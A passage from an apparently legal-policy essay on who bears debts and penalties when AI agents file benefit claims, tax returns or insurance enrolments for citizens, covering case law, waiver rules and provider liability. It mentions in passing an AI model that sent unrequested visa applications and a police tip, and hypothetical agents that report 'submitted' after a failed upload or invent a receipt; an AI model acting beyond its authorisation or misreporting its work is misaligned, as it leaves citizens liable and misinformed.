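A federal regulation lets people cancel marketplace coverage retroactively if someone else enrolled them without their knowledge or consent. They must demonstrate this to the marketplace and request the cancellation within 60 days of discovering the enrolment. The time limit is reasonable, since it starts only when the person finds out. The burden of proof is harder to meet, because someone who never spoke to a broker has no recorded conversation to offer as evidence.

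The broker can produce evidence much more easily. Brokers must keep a record of consent, such as an email or a recorded call, and hand it over if CMS asks. If the broker has no record, that strongly supports the complaint. But CMS did not routinely review these records, and two organisations told GAO that the records were easy to forge.

Anthropic admitted that its model had sent the visa applications, so nobody had to prove it. If one had used a real person's details, the admission would have been that person's best evidence that they had not sent it. Someone named on a filing made by a less forthcoming company, or by software that keeps no logs, would have only their own denial as evidence.

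If a citizen credibly denies having consented to a filing, it would be fairer to require the public body to show that they did, and to let it demand records from whoever filed. A signed mandate could serve as evidence if it covered the filing in question. Some people will lie. Someone who agreed to a health plan and then received a tax bill, for example, has a motive to deny agreeing to it. Officials can check whether that person used the insurance, answered letters about it or gave the broker documents that only they had. For a cash benefit, they can check whose bank account received the money and whether the person spent it, though spending it is weak evidence of consent if the person was expecting other payments at the time.

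### Undoing the filing

The false visa applications and the police tip needed little correction, since nobody had acted on them. A health plan is harder to undo because an insurer, several doctors and the tax authority may all have relied on it.

If a broker enrolled someone who wanted no plan, the marketplace can cancel the coverage, from its first day if necessary. If a broker switched someone's plan, the marketplace also has to restore the old one, and the insurers may need to sort out bills for treatment in between. Each year the marketplace sends the consumer and the Internal Revenue Service a Form 1095-A, which lists the person's coverage and the credit paid for it. After a false enrolment, the consumer needs a corrected or voided form, and may have to amend any tax return already filed using the wrong one.

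CMS (2024) reported in October that it had resolved 183,095 of the 183,553 complaints about unauthorised enrolment received from January to August, or 99.75%. "Resolved" does not mean that CMS upheld every complaint or that everyone got their money back. The process was also slow. CMS (2024) had said in May that cases from January to March took about 27 days, and by October the figure was about 52, a long wait for someone who needs a prescription that the wrong plan doesn't cover.

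CMS also planned to reverse some enrolments without waiting for a complaint. Blue KC told its brokers that a weekly process would identify and cancel new enrolments, often duplicates, submitted by brokers with no connection to the consumer's existing broker. The insurer would then notify the consumer. This helps people who haven't noticed the problem, and a public body could do the same for a batch of filings from one faulty AI agent. But some consumers will have chosen the new broker deliberately, and cancelling their enrolment would itself be a change they had not authorised. They need notice and a quick way to object before they lose coverage.

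While a dispute is open, the public body should suspend any debt or penalty that depends on the filing. Otherwise someone could have to repay a tax credit for insurance they never chose while CMS is still deciding whether to cancel it. After the dispute, the person needs written confirmation that the filing was not theirs, because other offices may have copied the false income figure or relied on it. Correcting the marketplace's record will not automatically correct those copies, and the person may not know which offices have them.

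## When an agent's error becomes the citizen's debt or penalty

The parent in the £3,850 example cannot complain that the AI agent filed without authority, because they wanted to claim and gave it the job. When the benefit office asks for its money back, the parent answers that the agent chose the £600 figure. This helps only if the figure does not count as the parent's statement, or if the law spares people some of the consequences of statements that do count as theirs. Almost everywhere, the first argument is available only in limited circumstances, and the second is available more often, particularly when the state wants to punish the parent as well as recover the money.

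### Whose statement it is

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains when an agent's acts bind the principal. *Actual authority* covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably took the instruction to include. In the paper's example, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The manager never mentioned couriers, but a reasonable assistant would have thought the choice was theirs, so the manager probably has to bear the cost.

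*Apparent authority* protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that somebody may act for the principal. A taxpayer who dismisses an accountant without telling the tax office may still be bound by what the accountant agrees the following week. Desai and Riedl point out that without rules holding principals to their agents' bargains, a principal could keep the profitable ones and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

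If a human assistant had completed the parent's claim, the parent would have few grounds for dispute. Permission to make a claim includes permission to enter wages, and an assistant who enters them wrongly is still acting within that permission.

But an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. According to the commentary in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). Both roles require legal capacity, which individuals, companies and public bodies have. A program is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it. The Institute limited this to programs available "at present", and Powell argues that software able to cope with unforeseen situations should qualify as a legal person. That would do little for the parent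 unless the software also had money to cover the loss.

Treating the agent as a tool makes it hard to apply the limits on authority that protect a principal. Suppose the parent asks only whether they qualify for a benefit, and the agent submits a claim. With a human assistant, a court would ask whether the assistant could reasonably have believed that the parent wanted a claim. It can't sensibly ask that about a tool. It might ask instead what an ordinary user would expect the product to do with that instruction, but agency law doesn't supply that test.

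### Software under electronic-transactions law

American states dealt with a simpler version of this problem when companies started letting computers order stock. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a record, without a person reviewing it. According to the official comments, such a program is its user's tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

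Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. One example is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stocks run low. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no one knew what either was doing.

Under Section 10, individuals who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it.

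This escape would be of little use to the parent because it covers a slip by an individual. The drafters classed a mistake by a program as a system error and left it mainly to the ordinary law of mistake. The escape would probably also be unavailable if the benefit office's website had a confirmation screen, even if the parent's agent clicked through it without showing it to anyone. The parent has also spent the money, which is a further obstacle.

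The act applies only partly to dealings with government. Its definition of a transaction includes "governmental affairs", so section 9 can apply to a filing that a state office has agreed to accept electronically. But section 9 leaves the existing rules of attribution unchanged, and section 14 covers contracts, so it doesn't apply to a benefit claim. Government filings fall mainly under sections 17 to 19, which each state may adopt or leave out. Section 18 lets officials decide whether to accept electronic records and on what conditions, including criteria for any third party that helps someone file. A state benefit office could perhaps use this power to make AI agents identify themselves. Because the act is state law, it doesn't set the filing rules of federal bodies such as the IRS and the Social Security Administration.

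The drafters assumed that a program would stay within its preset instructions. They also thought programs might learn to act autonomously within the act's useful life, and they expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Language models can now act this way, since one that mistakes fortnightly pay for monthly pay isn't following a rule that anybody wrote. Still, a court would need a strong reason to decide that a claim made in the parent's name, at the parent's request and for the parent's benefit, was nobody's statement, so the £600 will most likely count as the parent's debt.

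### Signing a form one has not read

An American who files through a tax preparer signs IRS Form 8879. By signing, the taxpayer declares "under penalties of perjury" that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the return is true, correct and complete. They also authorise the preparer to add the taxpayer's signature and send the return.

A declaration like this makes attribution much harder to dispute. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a signature is any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts intending to sign, and clicking "I agree" can be enough. The definition doesn't require the signer to have read the document. Contract law has long held people to documents they signed without reading, and a public body can reasonably expect a declaration made to it to be binding in the same way.

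To commit perjury, a person must at least not believe the false statement they make. A parent who signs a form with no idea what it contains has not lied about the £600. But they have vouched for a belief they never formed, which is good evidence of carelessness, and carelessness is often enough for a civil penalty.

What a declaration adds is less clear when the agent makes it. Suppose the parent gave general permission in March and the agent ticked the box in September. The parent intended somebody to sign forms, but had no knowledge or belief about this one. Form 8879 avoids this problem because the taxpayer sees the finished return before signing. If public bodies want declarations to keep their meaning, they should probably require the same order when people use AI agents.

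### Repayment and punishment

Recovering an overpayment puts both sides back where they should have been, at least on paper, but a penalty leaves the citizen worse off than if there had been no mistake. Most systems consider fault before imposing a penalty, but they differ a good deal on whether fault affects the debt.

Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, the Department for Work and Pensions may recover any overpayment of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, even if its own staff caused the error. For many older benefits, it generally had to show first that someone had misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. A Universal Credit claimant can appeal to a tribunal about how much they were entitled to, but not about the decision to recover the overpayment. The department can waive recovery, but normally does so only in exceptional cases,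 and a claimant who is refused a waiver can ask the High Court to review the refusal. Fault matters mainly to whether the claimant is also penalised. A claimant who negligently gives wrong information and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it can face a £50 civil penalty.

In the United States, the Social Security Act bars the Social Security Administration from recovering an overpayment from someone who was without fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the programme or be "against equity and good conscience". Recovery defeats the purpose if it takes income that the person needs for ordinary living expenses. It can be against equity and good conscience if, for instance, the person gave up a valuable right because they were counting on the money.

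Under the regulations, people are at fault if they made a statement they knew or should have known was incorrect, or accepted a payment they knew or could have been expected to know was wrong. Officials must take account of the person's age, education, language and any physical or mental limitation. A mistake by the Administration does not by itself excuse someone who was also at fault.

Australia looks at who caused the debt. The government must waive the part that resulted solely from its own administrative error, provided that the person received the money in good faith and some conditions about timing are met. "Solely" is a demanding word. If the citizen's agent entered the wrong wage, the debt has another cause, so this waiver is unavailable even if an official overlooked an obvious discrepancy for ten months. (An agent that government itself supplied might change the answer.)

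Australian officials can also waive a debt in special circumstances, though usually not if the debtor or another person knowingly made a false statement. A human helper who forges a childcare receipt knows it is false, which would usually rule out the waiver. But software is not a person and arguably knows nothing, so if it invents the receipt, the citizen might still qualify, provided no human knew about the receipt.

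A French law of 10 August 2018 created a *droit à l'erreur*, a right to make a mistake. It covers people who break a rule for the first time or make a factual mistake when describing their situation. The public body may not fine them, or withhold a benefit due to them as a sanction, if they correct the mistake on their own initiative or by the deadline the body sets when it asks them to. The law doesn't protect people who commit fraud or act in bad faith, which the public body has to prove, and it excludes some fields, such as sanctions that protect public health or the environment. It also doesn't cancel the debt. In France, the parent would avoid a penalty by correcting the £600, but would still owe the money overpaid during the ten months.

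The French rule suits agent errors well because it gives citizens a reason to report a mistake and doesn't require them to prove first how it arose. The American waiver offers far more to someone who has already spent the money, but an official must decide what the person knew or should have known. When an AI agent was involved, the decision may depend on what appeared on a screen months earlier.

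### When a human helper files late

Taxpayers have blamed their helpers for mistakes for decades, and American courts are least sympathetic when the mistake is a missed deadline. The penalty for filing late is 5% of the tax due for each month or part of a month, up to 25%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS. A taxpayer can avoid it by showing "reasonable cause" and no wilful neglect.

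In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the executor of an estate gave a lawyer all the records and asked several times about the tax return, but the lawyer missed the deadline. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty. It set a firm rule that relying on someone else to file is not reasonable cause for filing late, because it takes no expertise to know that a return has a due date. But the Court said a taxpayer may reasonably rely on a professional's advice about the law, such as advice that no tax is due, because checking it would take the expertise the taxpayer was paying for.

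What happened in the Eleventh Circuit case *Wayne Lee v. United States* (2023) could easily happen with an AI agent. Lee, a surgeon in Florida, had an accountant prepare his returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Each year he reviewed the return and signed Form 8879. The accountant never submitted any of them and, according to Lee, told the IRS that his software couldn't handle such complex returns. The IRS had the wrong address for Lee, so no letters reached him. He found out in December 2018, when an IRS agent came to his office. By then it was too late to apply a $288,409 overpayment from 2014 to his later taxes, and he also owed more than $70,000 in penalties.

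Lee argued that he had nothing left to do once he had signed the form. The appeals court disagreed, because signing only authorised the accountant to file. An electronic return counts as filed only when the IRS acknowledges accepting it. Lee could have asked for the acknowledgement, checked beforehand that the firm's software could handle his returns, or filed them on paper himself. He had sued the accountant and settled, but the court held that the accountant's liability to him did not cancel his own liability to the IRS.

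The rule can penalise taxpayers even when their agent has deceived them. Procedurally Taxing's *Boyle strikes again* describes the case of Lindsay, a prisoner who gave a lawyer power of attorney over his affairs. The lawyer assured him that he was filing the returns, but filed none for 2012 to 2015 and embezzled Lindsay's money. Lindsay still owed the penalties. The Taxpayer Advocate Service asked in *Extend Reasonable Cause Defense for the Failure-to-File Penalty* (2022) for the reasonable cause defence to cover taxpayers who rely on a preparer to file electronically, and it raised the subject again in 2024.

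An agent that reports "submitted" after a failed upload would leave its user in Lee's position. The precaution the court had in mind is at least easy. The user can look for the receipt on the public body's own website instead of relying on the agent's report.

### When the return is on time but wrong

Courts excuse taxpayers more readily when the problem is a wrong figure. The usual American penalty is 20% of the tax underpaid, but it doesn't apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. That generally depends most on how hard the taxpayer tried to get the tax right.

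Taxpayers who blamed their software for errors mostly lost in court. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court remarked that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have repeated the line since. In *Bulas v. Commissioner* (2011), the court rejected an accountant's defence that he had used TurboTax, the best-known American tax program. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* reports the same result for a taxpayer named Bulakites, who couldn't document the loss he had deducted.

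In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the US Tax Court cancelled a $1,859 penalty against Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney who had made a mistake while using tax software. His wife had received interest from a trust, along with a Schedule K-1, a tax form neither of them had seen before. Olsen bought a more advanced version of his software to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made an error in the remaining information, so the interest did not appear properly on the return. He missed the error even though he reviewed the return and ran the program's checks. The judge called it an isolated transcription error by someone who "did not bury his head in the sand". The additional tax was no longer in dispute.

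The judgment is not a precedent because Olsen had used a simplified procedure for small cases. *Isolated Transcription Errors and Tax Preparation Software* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2012) contrasted it with an unbroken run of taxpayer defeats, and Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, thought the court was wrong to accept a "TurboTax defence". That label is slightly unfair to the judge, who excused Olsen's own mistake because of the care he had otherwise taken. The outcome was similarly generous in *Andersen*, a case without software described in *Omitted Income, Accuracy-Related Penalties and Reasonable Cause* (Tax Notes, 2013). The taxpayers left out about $28,000 of wages but avoided the penalty because they had made one mistake after a history of compliance.

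A couple named Busch did worse, though their error looks more forgivable. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. The program didn't accept cents, dropped the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. The judge agreed that honest mistakes happen and that users may not understand a program's limitations, but thought the couple's real mistake was failing to review a return on which the figure stuck out "like a sore thumb". Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* concludes that taxpayers tend to do better if the software got a point of tax law wrong than if it made a clerical error that anyone could have caught.

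The *Bunney* line fits AI agents badly because the parent's input, a genuine payslip, was correct and the software produced a wrong answer from it. *Busch* is closer, but the two-million-dollar deduction there was absurd at a glance, whereas a parent who carefully compared the form with the payslip would have found £600 on both. Only the word "monthly" on the form would have revealed the error.

### The British rule on a taxpayer's agent

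Under Schedule 24 to the British Finance Act 2007, a taxpayer is liable to a penalty when someone submits a document on their behalf that contains a careless inaccuracy, unless the taxpayer satisfies HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) that they took reasonable care to avoid it. The standard penalty for carelessness is 30% of the tax at stake. HMRC can reduce it to 15% if the taxpayer cooperates after HMRC has begun asking questions, and to nothing if the taxpayer reports the error before that.

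The First-tier Tribunal's *Sunil Joseph v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023) shows how much checking this requires. Joseph was a social worker whose employer deducted his tax. He hired a man who said he used to work for HMRC and who asked only for Joseph's P60s, the annual statements of pay and tax. The man filed five returns claiming invented losses from self-employment, as well as travel expenses and professional fees. HMRC repaid £22,750.40, of which the man kept 10%. Joseph accepted that he had to return the money and appealed only against the penalty of £3,412.56, which was 15% of the repayment.

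Joseph lost because the tribunal thought that a reasonable taxpayer would have checked the man's credentials and looked at the returns he filed. To produce a repayment of about £5,500 a year, the returns had to show something like £27,500 in expenses, and Joseph knew that he had not spent that money. He needed only "a basic and factual level" of care to notice this, not any knowledge of tax.

A defence of reasonable care sometimes succeeds. VATupdate's *Udlaw Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2020) reports that a company understated its VAT, the British sales tax, by £24,933. The company paid the tax promptly and without argument, and a tribunal cancelled its £3,846.19 penalty because it had taken reasonable care over its returns.

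It may not matter much whether an AI agent counts as "P's agent" in Schedule 24, where P is the taxpayer. If the software is a tool, the taxpayer has filed the document personally, and HMRC must ask whether the taxpayer was careless. If it counts as an agent, the taxpayer can still avoid a penalty by showing reasonable care. Either way, the outcome depends on what the taxpayer did to choose the software sensibly and check its work.

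### Rulings on AI chatbots

In 2025 and 2026 judges began to deal with taxpayers who had used AI, mostly in their legal arguments. Marc Gunnarsson had claimed coronavirus support as a self-employed person when he was a director or employee of a company. Representing himself, he sent HMRC a draft argument that cited three nonexistent decisions, according to *Use of AI criticised in tax case*, an article from the English accountancy body ICAEW. He removed the citations, and accepted at the hearing that he had used AI. In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), the Upper Tribunal confirmed that HMRC could recover the payments. He had not met the scheme's conditions, so he would have lost even without the invented cases.

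In *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026), a dispute about a restaurant's unreported income, the US Tax Court received a brief that cited fictitious case law. Judge Holmes called such a brief "a recipe for sanctions", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* uses the case to warn tax professionals to verify AI output. At a hearing in March 2026, a Tax Court judge also questioned an IRS lawyer about apparent AI use in one of the IRS's own motions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*.

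None of these rulings decides whether someone who trusted an AI agent with the return itself had reasonable cause for an error. The nearest existing rule concerns professional advice. American courts generally ask whether the adviser was a competent professional, whether the taxpayer supplied all the necessary information, and whether the taxpayer actually relied on the advice in good faith. This defence often fails even with human advisers. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* describes one such case, *Ataya*. A general-purpose chatbot has no professional qualification, so a taxpayer who relied on one would probably fail the first part of the test.

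There is a better case for relying on an assistant inside a commercial tax program. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) says these assistants generally draw on the tax code, regulations, IRS guidance and the company's own experience, and that accountants and tax law experts review the material. A customer might fairly think the result resembles professional advice. But in discussing whether relying on AI can excuse a taxpayer, the law firm Wood LLP points to the Service's position on AI advice that no professional has vetted for the taxpayer. If people must pay an accountant to check the assistant, the defence will mostly help those who could already afford an accountant.

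### Choosing a tool that one cannot check

The case for holding users responsible for their agents' errors is straightforward. The parent chose the agent, saved an afternoon by using it and decided how closely to check its work, while the benefit office had no say in any of this. If people could excuse errors by blaming the software, they would have less reason to choose a reliable product or read what it wrote, and dishonest claimants would have an excuse that is hard to disprove. The judges in *Lee* also worried that, because about 90% of individual American tax returns are filed electronically, nearly everyone would have an excuse for filing late if the complexity of electronic filing counted as one.

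But choosing a tool gives the user very little control over it. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does, so the law's simple pairing of principal and agent does not fit. The parent can't inspect the model or find out how often it misreads payslips. Many people use an agent because they find the form too difficult, and they are the least able to check the result.

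This reply is strong for some errors and weak for others. A parent cannot reasonably check the agent's reading of a benefit regulation, just as Boyle's executor could have relied on a lawyer's view of whether tax was due. But a parent does know how often their wages arrive. Joseph lost because the false entries concerned his own life, and he needed no technical knowledge to see that they were false. He could have asked to see the returns, however, whereas an ordinary user has much less opportunity to catch even a simple factual mistake if the agent's approval screen shows "Your claim is ready" and hides the figures two menus down.

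The law also should not reward people for failing to check. If parents could be at fault for missing an error only when they had opened the form, they would be safer not opening it. The American regulation on fault avoids this because fault depends on what the person should have known. When someone uses an AI agent, that should mean what a reasonable user would have noticed on the screens the person was shown, including any they skipped.

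Choice alone therefore seems a poor reason for a penalty. A penalty should also require that the citizen failed to do something that was practical for them. Choice is a better reason for repayment, but the main reason for repayment is simply that the parent received money the law had allotted to other purposes. A parent who spent the money on rent in good faith has a decent argument against repaying it. Whether the provider should then bear the loss is a separate matter between the provider and the parent.

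Better design would prevent many of these disputes. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain themselves not only after they act but also before, so that users can stop a mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already gives whoever runs a program a reason to add a confirmation step for the people who deal with it. This parent earns £15,600 a year, and many parents in the same position would have noticed the error if a screen had read "You are telling us that you earn £600 a month, or £7,200 a year".

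### The £3,850 under two sets of rules

Suppose the benefit is Universal Credit. Employers normally report wages to the department automatically, but in this example that reporting has failed and the department has asked the parent for the figure. The example also leaves out the details of how the department counts fortnightly pay.

The department can recover the whole £3,850 even if the parent has logs proving that the agent entered the £600. The logs could support a request for a waiver, along with evidence of illness or severe hardship, but the parent cannot count on getting one. They would be more useful for challenging the £50 penalty, particularly if the parent reported the error as soon as they discovered it.

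Since April 2025, the department has normally limited deductions to 15% of a claimant's standard allowance, the basic amount of Universal Credit. A single parent aged 25 or over has a standard allowance of about £425 a month, so the deduction would be roughly £64. At that rate, the parent would take about five years to repay ten months of overpayments.

Now suppose the parent lives in the United States and receives Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled or older people with little money. The Social Security Administration runs it and applies nearly the same waiver test as it does to its other payments. The overpayment stays at £3,850 to keep the comparison simple.

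The parent asks for a waiver, and the Administration generally stops collecting while it considers the request. An official has to decide whether the parent should have known that the £600 was wrong. If the agent displayed "monthly earnings: £600" above the approval button, the parent will have a weak case. If it displayed only a summary, or if the parent has a learning disability, the case is much stronger. The official will also consider whether the payments should have alerted the parent. A new claimant has no earlier amount to compare them with, but a notice stating the monthly income used to calculate the award would have given the parent another chance to spot the mistake.

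If such a notice arrived at the end of the fourth month, the official might decide that the parent was without fault until then and at fault afterwards. The first four months come to £1,540 (4 × £385), and the Administration could waive that part if the parent needs their income for rent and food. The other six months, £2,310, would remain a debt. If no notice had shown the figure and the parent had no other reason to suspect it, the official could waive the entire £3,850.

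## What the company behind the agent owes

If the parent repays the £3,850 and then tries to recover it from the provider, the provider's best defence may be the ordinary rule on damages. Courts usually award the sum that would put people where they would have been without the mistake, and without this one the parent would never have received the £3,850. The provider can therefore argue that the parent has only handed back money that was never theirs. The parent could still claim what the mistake cost on top of the debt, such as the £50 penalty, or the cancellation fee for a nursery place they took because the extra £385 a month seemed to cover it.

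An error in the other direction does more lasting damage. Suppose the agent had wrongly told the parent that they didn't qualify for a benefit of £385 a month, and the parent found out ten months later. The Department for Work and Pensions backdates Universal Credit by no more than a month, and only for a short list of reasons such as illness. Bad advice from software is not on the list, so the parent would have lost all £3,850.

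Lawyers call both kinds of harm *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Some legal claims cover it and others don't, so the type of claim can matter more to the citizen than how careless the provider was.

### Contract terms and accuracy guarantees

A citizen can recover losses through a contract claim, but must show that the provider broke a promise, that this caused the losses, and that both sides could have foreseen losses of that kind when they made the contract. The provider's terms usually make this difficult. American providers of consumer AI services commonly supply them "as is", tell users to check the output, and cap compensation at recent fees or $100, whichever is more. Many also require arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court.

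British law gives such terms less effect. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot contract out of that duty. It can limit compensation, but not to less than the consumer paid, and a court can disregard an unfair limit. The parent would still have to prove a lack of care, for example by showing that the provider had never tested the agent on fortnightly payslips. If the agent counts as digital content instead of a service, it must be fit for its purpose even if the provider took reasonable care, but the digital content rules generally protect only people who paid.

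Some tax-software companies promise more than the law requires. TurboTax offers to pay any penalty and interest that a customer owes because of an error in its calculations, and H&R Block makes a similar promise. Neither guarantee ordinarily covers the extra tax, which the customer would have owed anyway. TaxAct offers up to $100,000, including any shortfall in a refund caused by an error in its program.

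These guarantees cover the program's calculations, not the numbers it starts with. That was reasonable when customers typed in the numbers themselves. But an AI agent reads the payslip and chooses the number. In the parent's case, every calculation after that was correct, so a guarantee limited to calculation errors would pay nothing, not even the £50. If providers want people to trust agents with their paperwork, they should guarantee that the agent copies and converts figures correctly from the documents it receives.

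### Misleading advertising and DoNotPay

Consumer law also covers the claims a company makes to sell its product. The best-known American case about AI and legal paperwork concerns DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". Its features included appeals against parking tickets, a kind of filing an AI agent might make. The *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection authority, accused the company of deceptive advertising. Subscribers paid $36 every two months during the period it covers.

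According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check their quality. The service was built partly on a connection to ChatGPT. A user who wanted to sue over an assault described the incident in a short phrase, and the chatbot answered any further question with a message about updating their profile. The service then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

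The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and write to people who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order also bars it from advertising that a product performs like a professional, including a lawyer or an accountant, unless it has reliable evidence. One member of the public asked for clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, but the FTC chose instead to stop the company from overstating what the service could do.

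The order binds only DoNotPay, but any provider that advertises an agent as equal to a tax adviser without testing it risks similar action. Such action would help the parent much less. The FTC's case was about advertising, so the agency didn't have to prove that anyone had lost a parking appeal, and the order doesn't tie the $193,000 to such losses. The money may go towards refunds, and anything left over goes to the US Treasury.

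Private individuals cannot sue under the federal law the FTC used, but many states have consumer laws that allow them to sue. In Britain, a consumer can sometimes recover financial loss and compensation for distress if a misleading claim was a significant factor in their decision to buy. The parent would need to identify the claim, show that it misled them and connect it to the loss. A claim that the agent "checks every figure before you file" might be enough, but "helps you with benefit forms" probably would not.

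### Negligence and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Someone who cannot rely on a contract may still sue in negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused their loss. Courts are wary of finding such a duty for pure economic loss, because one careless statement could make a company liable to very many people. The main exception is when a company takes responsibility for giving someone information or doing a task for them, and that person reasonably relies on the company.

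Jake Moffatt won on this basis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated this.

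Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

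The rejection of the separate-entity argument should carry over to AI agents, which cannot be sued in their own right (Mukherjee and Chang (2026), *Operational Agency*). The decision is weak authority for anything more. It does not bind other courts, and Steve Hedley, an Irish legal academic, thought the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed" (Hedley (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It also isn't clear that the chatbot used AI, according to *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan.

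Air Canada was also describing its own fares to its own customer, whereas the provider of the parent's agent has to interpret the government's rules and may have warned users to check the result. Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

If the agent wrongly told a parent not to claim, the parent would be in much the same position as Moffatt, who relied on a false statement and lost money. The parent with the £600 error has a harder case, because they relied on the agent to do a task and received money they should not have had.

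California has put part of the tribunal's reasoning into statute. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's opponents included the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The law firm Baker Botts rightly describes the ban as narrow. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The section also creates no new right to sue for pure economic loss.

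The ban on blaming an AI's autonomy covers anyone who used the AI, so it can also apply to citizens. If an agent files an unwanted claim that interrupts another parent's payments, and that parent sues, the person who used the agent cannot defend themselves by saying the software acted on its own.

### The gap in European product liability

Product liability looks like the most promising claim, because the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, according to its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers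 free products that a company supplies commercially, but it exempts non-commercial open-source software.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the claim is plausible, the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot exclude its liability by contract, but a court can reduce the award if the claimant was also at fault.

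None of this helps someone who has only lost money. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Under its preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself create liability. A parent who loses £3,850 in benefits because of an agent therefore has no claim under the directive, though they might have one if the agent had deleted their family photographs.

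Two possible ways around this exist, but neither helps much. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a parent who became ill because of the debt could claim for treatment and lost earnings. They still could not recover the lost benefit, because the illness did not cause that loss. A lawyer might also argue that entering £600 in a monthly box corrupted the parent's data. That argument seems weak, since the payslip was still intact and the form had never contained the right figure.

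Governments cannot add lost benefits to the list when they put the directive into national law, because it bars them from giving more or less protection than it does. They can keep or create claims based on something other than a product defect, such as contract or fault. British and American product liability law also generally excludes pure economic loss. American courts must also decide whether an agent is a product. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that software has features of both products and services, and that greater autonomy moves AI agents closer to services. A customer suing over a service usually has to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

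A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A citizen with a financial loss therefore has to rely on national contract and negligence law, without the help with evidence that the product directive gives the claimants it covers.

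### Rules for paid preparers

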